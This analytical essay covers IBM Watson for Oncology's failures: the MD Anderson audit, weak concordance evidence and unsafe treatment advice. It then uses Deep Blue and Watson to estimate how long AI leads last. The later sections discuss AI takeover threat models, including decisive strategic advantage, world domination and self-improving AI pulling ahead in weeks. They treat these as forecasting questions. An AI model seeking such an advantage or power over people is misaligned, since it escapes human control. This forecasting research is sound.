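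This training taught Watson which treatments the doctors preferred, but not whether those treatments worked or how long patients lived. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this a "very unapologetic bias". He thought that long experience was the next best thing to a randomised trial, and that doctors who rarely saw a particular cancer should be able to draw on it. That is a reasonable case for sharing expert opinion, but sharing it is a much less ambitious goal than discovering new treatments.

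The work was also slow. After nearly six years, Watson for Oncology covered seven types of cancer, though IBM expected it to cover twelve by the end of 2017. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, said a single conference presentation had changed the treatment guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week. Watson could not change that fast because the team had to add new literature and new cases.

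### What went wrong at MD Anderson

MD Anderson signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012. The hospital wanted an "Oncology Expert Advisor" that would read patients' records and medical literature, so that doctors in community practices could give the same level of care as MD Anderson's specialists. The project began with one group of blood disorders. According to CIO, it added five types of leukaemia after eight months and lung cancer two years later, and the hospital extended IBM's contract 12 times.

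IBM ended its support in September 2016. By then MD Anderson had spent $62.1 million, according to a University of Texas audit cited in *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (McCallion, 2017). About $39 million went to IBM and most of the rest to the consulting firm PwC. The hospital had never used the system to treat patients in regular practice, and nobody had tried it elsewhere. IBM's agreement with the hospital described the system as not ready for clinical use and prohibited its use in treatment.

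The auditors examined contracts, purchasing and compliance. They found that the hospital had awarded most of the contracts without competition and had paid contractors whether or not they finished the agreed work. They did not examine how well the system worked, and they warned readers not to take the audit as an opinion on the system's scientific basis.

IBM replied, fairly, that the audit had assessed purchasing and not the value of the system. But according to *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*, the company added that Watson had reached 90 percent accuracy in lung cancer, "as reported in the state's finding". The auditors had only recorded what the hospital's cancer staff told them about an internal test. In the same passage, quoted by Ars Technica, the staff also said that the system needed significant updating before they could test it further.

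One reason was that MD Anderson had replaced its electronic records system in 2016. The team had built and tested the adviser with the old system and never connected it to the new one, so it could no longer receive current patient data.

Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT that her team had spent countless hours teaching Watson to read records full of abbreviations, errors and different styles of writing. Even with readable records, she said, there were too few patients to learn from. A hospital might have 10,000 patients with lung cancer, which Chin said was "still not a very big number". If researchers sorted those patients by four stages, five genetic types, three age groups and four treatments, they would have 240 groups with an average of about 42 patients in each. Doctors would also have chosen the treatments for reasons that themselves affect survival.

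*More Trainwreck Thoughts*, a hostile commentary by Dinsmore, argues that messy records can't have stopped the project, because the team would not have asked to expand it after discovering an insurmountable problem. This is not very convincing, since teams often expand projects before they understand how hard they are. Dinsmore's other argument is stronger. Chin told the auditors that the team had been unable to test the adviser at other hospitals partly because of "a lack of engagement or interest" from them. If so, better records at MD Anderson would not have been enough to make the adviser a success.

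IBM maintained that the project had succeeded as research and that MD Anderson could probably have deployed the system. The audit doesn't show whether IBM was right. It is good evidence of bad management but weak evidence about whether Watson could choose the right treatments.

### How often did doctors agree with Watson?

Most published research on Watson for Oncology measured *concordance*, the share of patients for whom its recommendation matched the doctors' choice. Some researchers compared Watson with a tumour board, a group of specialists who meet to decide on treatment, and others with doctors' decisions in ordinary practice. The rate of agreement varied greatly.

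| Place and cancer | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Manipal, India: breast | 638 | 93% |
| Shanghai, China: colon and rectal | 250 | 91% |
| Qingdao, China: stomach | 235 | 54.5% |
| Copenhagen, Denmark: unpublished | not reported | about 33% |
| South Korea: breast | 95 | 23.2% |

The Shanghai result comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*. Wu and colleagues give the Korean result as the lowest among 26 studies of Watson. STAT reported the Danish figure, after which the hospital decided not to buy the system.

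The best-known result is from Manipal Hospital in Bengaluru. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's advice in 2016 with decisions the hospital's tumour board had made between 2014 and 2016. Treatments had changed in the meantime, so the board took a blinded second look at every case in which it had disagreed with Watson. Agreement rose from 77 to 93 percent, according to *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020). About 100 of the 638 cases therefore changed from disagreement to agreement.

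Allowing for new treatments was reasonable, but the board reviewed only the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, so the second review could only raise the score. If it had also reviewed the cases where it had agreed, it might have changed its mind about some of those too. Three of the authors worked for Watson Health, IBM's medical division, and a fourth had retired from IBM Research.

The result also depends on what counts as agreement. The Manipal team counted a match if the board's treatment was either green or orange. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies from China, India and Korea and found 81.5 percent agreement by the same generous rule. When only green treatments counted, agreement was 52.7 percent, though that figure includes some extra patients. In the studies with full details, doctors had chosen a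 red treatment for nearly one patient in ten.

Agreement also varied widely between cancers in Zhou and colleagues' study. By the generous rule, it was about 89 percent for breast cancer, 85 percent for colon and rectal cancer, 80 percent for lung cancer and only 58 percent for stomach cancer. Agreement was usually lower for cancers that had spread to other organs, but for lung cancer it rose from 63 percent in the earlier stages to 91 percent in the last.

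Many of these groups were small, so the differences are somewhat uncertain. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* gives results from Thailand for two sets of patients, one that doctors had already treated and one that they assessed as cases came in. Overall agreement was almost the same, at 81 percent in the first set and 80 percent in the second. But it fell from 94 to 76 percent for rectal cancer and rose from 56 to 78 percent for cervical cancer.

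Tian and colleagues explain one low score, from a study in Qingdao that compared Watson's advice with the treatment of 235 patients with stomach cancer. Of these, 55 had received a combination of two drugs, S-1 and oxaliplatin, that is common in China and Japan. Watson did not offer that combination, but it offered a similar one with a different first drug, following American practice. Including the local combination would have raised agreement from 54.5 to 77.9 percent. Another 11 patients had chemotherapy alone where Watson recommended adding radiotherapy, which Tian and colleagues say is less accepted in China because of its cost, its side effects and limited equipment.

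Insurance had a similar effect in South Korea, where researchers reported in 2017 that the national system did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. The Danish doctors complained that Watson gave too much weight to American studies. Watson's advice was of limited use to doctors who could not follow it, though low agreement in these countries doesn't necessarily mean that the advice was medically bad.

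### Why agreement does not show benefit

Suppose a group of doctors chooses the best treatment for 80 patients out of 100. A perfect system would disagree with them about the other 20, so its concordance would be 80 percent. Another system might repeat all 20 of the doctors' mistakes, agree with 60 of their good decisions and choose the wrong treatment for the remaining 20 patients. Its concordance would also be 80 percent, although it would be right for only 60 patients, 20 fewer than the doctors.

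High agreement can also mean that the system adds nothing new. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, STAT's reporters saw Watson recommend a chemotherapy that the doctors had already picked for a 73-year-old with lung cancer. One of the doctors said that Watson's background articles had made him more confident in the choice, but that he had learned nothing new from it.

Watson had the most to offer where there were no specialists. One hospital in Mongolia's capital had no cancer specialists, and its general doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100 percent of the time. Advice from Memorial Sloan Kettering was quite possibly much better than what these patients would otherwise have got. But nobody at the hospital was well placed to notice a bad recommendation, and STAT describes no comparison with earlier patients there.

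IBM did not run a clinical trial before selling the system. Andrew Norden, a former deputy health chief at IBM, said that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either, because their value was obvious. The comparison is weak because someone who jumps without a parachute will almost certainly die, while a patient whose doctor doesn't use Watson still gets the doctor's own choice of treatment, which may be just as good.

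Tian and colleagues did look at survival. Patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. After adjusting for cancer stage and two other features of the tumour, they estimated that the death rate was about 63 percent lower in the group whose treatment matched.

Watson probably didn't cause this striking difference. The doctors had chosen the treatments without Watson and entered the patients' details into it afterwards. About 21 percent of the matching group had stage I or II cancer, compared with 8 percent of the others, and a statistical adjustment may not remove all the effects of starting out healthier. About half of the patients who did not match had received the local drug combination, which Tian and colleagues consider about as effective as the one Watson offered. If they are right, the choice of combination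 can't explain why those patients died sooner.

A Korean study, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Oncology Clinical Decision Support System for Multidisciplinary Teams*, came closer to testing Watson in use. It compared 129 patients whose doctors used Watson with 156 whose doctors did not. But the group without Watson had more patients with the most advanced cancer, and the mix of cancer types also differed, so the comparison can't isolate Watson's effect. A convincing study would have randomly assigned patients or hospitals to care with or without Watson and then followed the patients.

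### The unsafe recommendations

In July 2018, STAT reported on internal IBM presentations from the previous summer. IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", according to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*. IBM was promoting Watson to hospitals at the time.

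Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) describes one case in which Watson recommended a drug that could cause severe or fatal bleeding for a patient who was already bleeding severely. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was a test of the system, not advice for a real patient. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) notes that no patients were harmed. IBM still called the program a success and said Watson had helped care for more than 84,000 patients.

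The presentations blamed IBM's engineers and Memorial Sloan Kettering for how they had trained Watson. According to *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, they had trained it on a few invented patients instead of real patient data, and on the opinions of a few specialists. This partly conflicts with STAT's 2017 account, in which the bladder cancer team planned to add real cases later. The training may have differed between cancers, or some of the real cases may have come too late.

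Invented patients are a sensible way to begin, because doctors can write one for each situation they want to cover. But these patients have only the complications the doctors thought to include. If none of the training patients is bleeding, the system can learn that a drug suits a certain cancer without learning that it is dangerous for someone who is bleeding. This could explain the bleeding example, though STAT's report does not establish that it does.

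The phrase "multiple examples" also gives no error rate. A few dangerous suggestions would be much less worrying among tens of thousands than among a hundred, especially if specialists checked each one. The risk was greatest for hospitals like the one in Mongolia.

Even specialists could find Watson's reasoning hard to check. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Kang normally used taxanes only when the cancer had spread there. Watson supported the recommendation with a study of patients whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, but could not explain why the study applied to a patient whose cancer had not.

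### Watson Health as a business

IBM set up Watson Health in 2015 and spent about $4 billion on companies with health data and software. The largest was Truven, which cost $2.6 billion and gave IBM access to 100 million patient records. By 2017 the division employed 7,000 people, and IBM expected health care to be a $200 billion market within several years.

Watson for Oncology could have supplied only a small part of the division's revenue. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. Even if IBM had been paid for all 84,000 patients, the fees would have totaled between about $17 million and $84 million over several years. Consulting would have added to this, but only a few dozen hospitals had adopted the system by September 2017, two of them in the United States.

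Other parts of the division also had trouble. In 2018 IBM scaled back a business that helped hospitals manage contracts tied to their performance. Officials blamed weak demand and changes to American health law, according to Healthcare Dive. IBM also laid off some Watson Health staff.

According to press reports in 2021, Watson Health had revenue of about $1 billion a year and did not make a profit. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell its health data and software to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion. The new owner renamed the business Merative. Its main products included an insurance claims database and a drug reference service, both acquired with Truven, and medical imaging software from another company IBM had bought.

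If the reported price is roughly right, IBM recovered perhaps a quarter of what it had paid for its health companies. The buyer mostly bought products that existed before IBM gave them the Watson name. The $1 billion in annual revenue is therefore poor evidence that IBM turned its *Jeopardy!* lead into a medical business.

### Was medicine too hard?

On *Jeopardy!*, IBM had 25,000 past clues with agreed answers. Cancer treatment has no comparable set of answers, because good doctors can disagree and nobody can see what would have happened to a patient on a different treatment. This is probably the most basic difficulty, although national guidelines do give a clear answer for many common cases.

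Simpler programs could follow those guidelines well. Wu and colleagues reviewed several that used decision trees, in which each answer about a patient leads to the next question until the program reaches a treatment. One German program, EasyOncology, agreed with a tumour board for 99 percent of 1,873 patients with prostate cancer, counting treatments it listed only for consideration. A Dutch program, Oncoguide, agreed for 81 percent of 109 patients with colon or rectal cancer. In 92 percent of the cases where it disagreed with the doctors, the guidelines had no recommendation.

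Computers could therefore match doctors on routine cases without anything like DeepQA. Specialists needed help mainly with the remaining cases, for which neither the guidelines nor Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors had strong evidence. To do better on those cases, Watson would have had to learn from treatment results, and IBM did not have enough suitable patient data.

Local practice explains many of Watson's low scores, as the Qingdao study shows. Other developers were able to reduce this problem. GC-CDSS, a Chinese program for stomach cancer, agreed with its tumour board on 93 percent of 213 patients, while Watson's agreement in Qingdao was 54.5 percent. The comparison is rough because the patients and hospitals differed, but the gap is much larger than the effect of the missing drug combination alone.

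IBM could also adapt Watson to local practice. Doctors at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand followed Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, so the hospital could add those treatments to Watson. But Nan Chen, who managed the program there, said the doctors saw little point in adding their own treatments to Watson and then having it recommend them back. The adapted version was more useful at a hospital in Mongolia that Chen's company mostly owned.

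Messy records were a serious obstacle at MD Anderson, but they can't explain the weak results of Watson for Oncology. At Jupiter, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details, so the software didn't have to read the records. Its advice still told the doctors little they didn't know.

Changes in guidelines affect every system of this kind, but IBM's method made the problem worse than it had to be. Kris complained that each update to Watson required new literature and new training cases. A program that stores guidelines as explicit rules is easier to correct, since a programmer can change the rule itself.

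### Language models after Watson

Large language models have since replaced Watson as the main general-purpose AI systems that hospitals and researchers try. In February 2025, Wu and colleagues searched for studies of treatment advice and included 15 that tested language models. All 15 used a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT. A few also tested Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama or Google's Bard, and none tested an IBM model. By early 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all offered language-model products to health-care organisations.

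These companies did not need to spend several years training a separate system for each cancer. Their models can read ordinary medical notes, and a hospital can give them its current guidelines as text. Chin's difficulties with records and Kris's with updates therefore came partly from the limits of the technology IBM had at the time.

The 15 studies are too small and too old to show how good the best models are now. Half of the language-model studies had 20 patients or fewer, while half of the Watson studies had about 245 or more. The newest model tested, GPT-4o, came out in 2024, and the models available in late 2026 are far more capable.

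Better models do not by themselves give researchers a way to tell which advice is correct. All 15 studies judged the language models by how well their advice matched a tumour board's, as many studies of Watson had done. By that measure, a model that gave better advice than the board would score lower for it. Wu and colleagues call for larger studies that test such systems in real meetings and measure patient outcomes. IBM could have started such studies when it first put Watson for Oncology on sale.

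## What can the two cases tell a forecaster about AI leads?

AI forecasters disagree about whether one project could get so far ahead that its rivals would never catch up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A project far ahead at one task would still have to turn that lead into power over everyone else before a rival matched it.

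Neither Deep Blue nor Watson came close to giving IBM a decisive advantage, and other systems probably matched both within a decade. But both leads lasted for years, and some forecasters think a much shorter lead could be decisive if the technology were powerful enough.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on small teams

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI leads in blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. Yudkowsky thought a small team could find a few deep insights, build an AI that improved its own code, and soon be far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought this was possible but unlikely.

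One of Hanson's examples in 2008 was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to build tools that would help the team build better tools. Few teams have been so far ahead, but Engelbart's team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have saved it, because good tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

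In the 2011 debate, Hanson said that secrets leak in every industry, so teams don't get very far ahead of each other. Yudkowsky answered that the history of technology was full of teams that had gotten far ahead. Hanson replied that they were "way ahead on a relatively narrow thing". Yudkowsky said he was only imagining a lead in the "relatively narrow, single technology of intelligence". Hanson compared intelligence to whatever makes New York a good city, which is thousands of little things. Yudkowsky thought it was more like a car, a machine with one design that does one job.

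Neither man mentioned Deep Blue or Watson in the debate, though the two systems would have been obvious examples of a narrow lead and Watson's broadcast had aired less than five months earlier. Kasparov's name came up once, when Yudkowsky listed him among people who doubted that technological change was accelerating.

Hanson did cite Watson a few days later, in a written summary of his position, as evidence that recent AI successes came from combining "a diversity of small contributions". That is a fair description of DeepQA, which had dozens of scoring programs. But a team of about 25 people combined them, and by 2010 their system was about 50 percentage points ahead of anything else tried on *Jeopardy!* clues. A system can therefore consist of many small contributions, most of them known to the whole field, and still give one team a large lead. However, IBM took four years to build that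 lead, while Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about an AI that might take over the world in weeks.

Hanson and Yudkowsky later argued about AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself the board game Go. Yudkowsky wrote about it in 2017 and Hanson replied, according to a web page also called *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

### Bostrom and Christiano on gaps between projects

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) lists both IBM machines in a table of programs that play chess, backgammon, Scrabble and other games. The table compares each program with the best human players, so it doesn't show leads over other programs. Bostrom wrote that a chess machine built with a special-purpose method "plays chess; it can do no other." He thought computer chess had turned out to be a smaller achievement than people once expected, because such a method was enough.

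*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarises Bostrom's discussion of gaps between projects for an online reading group. In the historical examples he looked at, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The summary doesn't mention Deep Blue or Watson, but their leads were unusually long by comparison.

Bostrom was concerned that a gap of ordinary length could matter much more if progress became very fast. Suppose two projects each double the capability of their systems every year, and one is six months ahead. Its systems are about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If both projects double every month instead, a six-month lead makes them 64 times as capable. The rival still needs only six months to reach the leader's current level, but the leader could do a great deal in that time.

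The AI researcher Paul Christiano took a different view in the same reading group, arguing that new technologies usually spread and that a small group with a better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He argued that such a group will normally sell or lease its technology, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the world. That would make its budget worth $10 trillion, which he noted was still a modest fraction of world output. He did not mention IBM's machines either.

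*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor in arguing for gradual progress. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) added that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build than the powerful AI itself, so someone will build the worse version first.

Chess machines did develop this way. Deep Thought 2 was already playing about 200 rating points below Kasparov two years before Deep Blue beat him. But the same IBM team built both machines, and gradual progress by the leader doesn't mean the second-best team is close behind.

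AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that a project can gain a decisive lead even when progress is gradual. It paraphrases the opposing view as saying that there will always be other projects "only slightly less powerful" than the leader. Chess in 1997 is a counterexample to that view. The best PC programs were probably 200 to 400 rating points behind Deep Blue, even though AI Impacts found that progress in computer chess was otherwise very regular.

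### What each side could take from the two cases

Someone who expects decisive leads could point out that a handful of people at IBM built Deep Blue, which was several years ahead even though most of their methods were public and commercial programmers were working hard on the same game. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* suggests that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could be as decisive militarily as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. Deep Blue and Watson both led for longer than that. On this view, IBM gained little only because chess and quizzes are worth little, and the same lead in weapons or AI research would have been worth far more.

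Hanson's side can answer that the two machines' large margins depended on their narrowness. Deep Blue got its margin from chips that could only play chess. DeepQA was more general, but it still needed new training data and expensive work for each new use. If large margins usually come from fitting a system closely to one task, it should be much rarer for a team to be far ahead at everything than at one task.

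The two leads also did not grow. In 2008 Hanson listed conditions that let the best competitor pull away from the others, including *cumulative advantage*, where earlier wins make later wins easier. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added *recursivity*, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Deep Blue's output was chess moves, which could not help Hsu design a better chip, and Watson's answers to quiz clues were no more useful to the people improving DeepQA.

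IBM could not have kept its chess lead by stopping one rival, because several programs caught up at about the same time. A competitor with enough money can also sometimes catch up by buying more computing power. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a 32-fold increase in computing made up for eight years of better software. Such an increase is expensive, but a rich company might pay for it to avoid defeat in something more important than chess.

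The two cases fit Hanson's reading better, but they are a weak test of Yudkowsky's view. When an audience member pressed the two men in 2011, both accepted that a lead is more likely to stay with one team if AI goes quickly from well below human ability to well above it, other speeds being equal. Chess programs took decades to cover that range. Yudkowsky could therefore have expected rivals to catch up with Deep Blue and still have expected a different result for an AI that improved itself in weeks.

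Yudkowsky also expected a sharp threshold, below which a nearly finished rival project might have nothing that works. He said that dialling 90 percent of his phone number correctly does not get you 90 percent of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson agreed that there could be such a threshold for computer copies of human brains, which would be useless until they were accurate enough, but thought it unlikely for AI in general. Chess has no such threshold. A program rated 100 Elo points below the best one still scores about 36 percent against it, and its makers can sell it and keep improving it.

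### When did the leads end?

Nobody can say exactly how long the two leads lasted, because IBM withdrew both machines. Each lead ended sometime between a date when rivals were still clearly behind and a later date when one had clearly caught up. Statisticians call such a duration *interval-censored*.

How long Deep Blue's lead in chess lasted depends on what counts as catching up. If a drawn match with the reigning champion is enough, Deep Fritz had caught up by October 2002, 5.4 years after Deep Blue's win. That is an upper bound, since a program may have been good enough earlier. The lower bound is less certain, but at the usual rate of progress, PC programs would have needed at least four years to make up even the lowest estimate of Deep Blue's margin. This suggests the lead lasted roughly 4 to 5.4 years.

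If only a match win against the champion counts, Deep Blue's lead had ended by December 2006, so it lasted at most 9.6 years. The lower limit is 5.4 years, when Deep Fritz played the champion and failed to win. That limit is uncertain, because a program strong enough to win a match can easily draw one.

Watson's lead lasted an estimated 4 to 9 years, with 6 to 7 as the best guess. If only *Jeopardy!* counts, the estimate has no upper limit, because no other machine has tried to beat the show's champions. Watson is still ahead by that measure, but it would be absurd to conclude that it still leads in AI.

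### From two durations to a baseline

The simplest baseline assumes only that Deep Blue's lead, Watson's lead and the next lead all come from the same pool. Before we know how long any of them lasts, each is equally likely to be the longest or the shortest. The next lead therefore has a one in three chance of outlasting both of IBM's and a one in three chance of being shorter than both.

If Watson's lead is taken as 6.5 years and a draw is enough to end Deep Blue's lead in chess, there is a one-in-three chance that the next lead lasts more than 6.5 years. If only a win ends Deep Blue's lead, there is the same chance that the next lead lasts more than 9.6 years. The difference of about three years comes entirely from the choice between a draw and a win.

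To estimate the chance of other durations, we have to assume something about when leads end. The easiest assumption is that rivals are equally likely to catch up at any time, however long the lead has already lasted. We can then estimate the yearly rate, r, by dividing the number of leads that ended by the total number of years they lasted:

r = 2 / (5.4 + 6.5) = 0.168

The chance that a lead lasts longer than t years is e^(−rt). With 9.6 years for chess, r falls to 0.124.

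| | Draw counts (5.4 years) | Only a win counts (9.6 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead | about 6 years | about 8 years |
| Half of leads end within | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| Chance of lasting more than 1 year | 85% | 88% |
| Chance of lasting more than 3 years | 60% | 69% |
| Chance of lasting more than 10 years | 19% | 29% |

The stricter criterion adds two years to the average lead and raises the chance of a ten-year lead by about half, but it has little effect on the chance that a lead lasts more than a year. The dispute about draws and wins therefore matters for forecasts about decades, but a forecaster who thinks a one-year lead would be decisive can mostly ignore it.

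These figures assume that the chess lead ended as late as possible under each criterion. If the program that could beat the champion arrived after 7.5 years, the midpoint of the range for a win, the average lead would be 7 years instead of 8.

These conclusions are far less certain than the table makes them look. With only two durations, a 90 percent confidence interval for the average lead runs from about 2.5 to 33 years if a draw counts, and from about 3.4 to 45 years if only a win does. Having so few cases adds much more uncertainty than the choice of criterion.

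The assumption of a constant rate is also wrong in a predictable way. Under this assumption, rivals have about a 15 percent chance of catching up in the first year if a draw counts. In 1997 the real chance was close to zero, because PC programs were hundreds of points behind and gained about 45 points a year. Their chances improved as the gap closed. For a leader that stands still after building a large margin, the table therefore underestimates the chance that the lead survives the first year or two and probably overestimates the chance of a very long lead.

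None of these calculations helps much in estimating the chance that a lead never ends. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has not happened yet by adding one to the number of times it has occurred, adding two to the number of cases, and dividing the first by the second. Neither machine's lead was permanent, so the rule gives (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or one in four. With no cases, it would give one in two. The two machines have lowered the estimate somewhat, but most of the 25 percent comes from the starting assumption, so it would be misleading to quote it as a finding about AI.

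### Which way are the estimates wrong?

A forecaster who uses these two cases as a baseline will almost certainly overestimate how long AI leads last. People remember Deep Blue and Watson because each reached a well-known goal well before anyone else. A fair sample would include many AI systems that led for a few months and hardly anyone remembers.

Weak incentives may also make the leads look longer than they were. Nobody had much reason to build a second machine to win on *Jeopardy!*, and a chess match against the champion needed a sponsor, so rivals in both games may have been good enough to win some time before they could prove it.

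Faster progress could also make the baseline too long for present-day AI. Hanson pointed out in 2011 that a year is a long time in a world economy that doubles every month. If rivals now improve several times as fast as chess programmers did, they will close a gap of the same size several times sooner. But a faster leader may also open a larger gap, so the net effect on the length of leads is uncertain.

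IBM's withdrawal has the opposite effect, because rivals catch up with a retired machine sooner than with one still being improved. If IBM had kept improving Deep Blue as fast as its rivals improved their programs, the rivals would never have caught up.

Neither Deep Blue nor Watson could improve itself. An AI that does useful research for its makers might let the leader progress at least as fast as its rivals, and then the lead would last indefinitely. Forecasts based on these two machines will therefore underestimate how long such a lead could last, by an amount we can't calculate from chess or quizzes. Rivals would presumably have AI researchers of their own, though, so the leader would gain only from the difference between its system and theirs.

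Openness probably shortened IBM's leads too. Hsu and Ferrucci both published a good deal about how their machines worked. Yudkowsky told the 2011 audience that his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. Hanson thought most firms accept some leaks because they also learn from other firms' leaks. A project that kept its methods secret could stay ahead longer than IBM did, but it would have to do without outside help.

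IBM built both machines, so the two cases are not fully independent. It chose both games partly for publicity, put unusual resources into winning, and stopped competing soon afterwards. Having IBM behind both cases does not clearly bias the estimate in either direction, but it makes the true uncertainty even wider than the confidence intervals indicate.

For another one-off contest like these, the biases that lengthen the estimate probably outweigh those that shorten it, so a typical lead would be shorter than six to eight years. Neither Deep Blue nor Watson sped up its makers' research. For an AI that does, this difference could easily outweigh all the other biases and make the lead longer.

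### Leads between companies that keep competing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell AI models to many of the same customers. None of them can retire its best model after a victory and expect to keep those customers, and any that falls behind has a strong reason to catch up. Their leads therefore differ from IBM's, and a forecaster has to measure them differently.

Comparing two companies' best models on the same test gives only the margin between them. Measuring the time to match requires a series of results. Suppose company A's model scores 60 percent in January, and company B's first reaches 60 percent in June. B took five months to match A's January result. But by June, A may have a new model that scores 75 percent, in which case B is still behind. A could stay ahead for ten years this way, even if B matched each of its results within five months.

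The commercial chess programs of 2002 to 2006 are a closer comparison for AI leads than Deep Blue, because their makers kept competing. But Rybka still took a large lead in 2006, so active competition does not guarantee that leads stay small.

Commercial rivalry can also lengthen a lead. A company with the best model can attract more customers and spend the extra revenue on computing and staff for the next one. IBM never got this cumulative advantage from chess. But to earn that revenue, the company has to sell access to its model, which lets competitors study how the model behaves. Keeping the model private reveals less but also brings in less revenue. IBM did not face this choice with Deep Blue because it had no chess product to sell.
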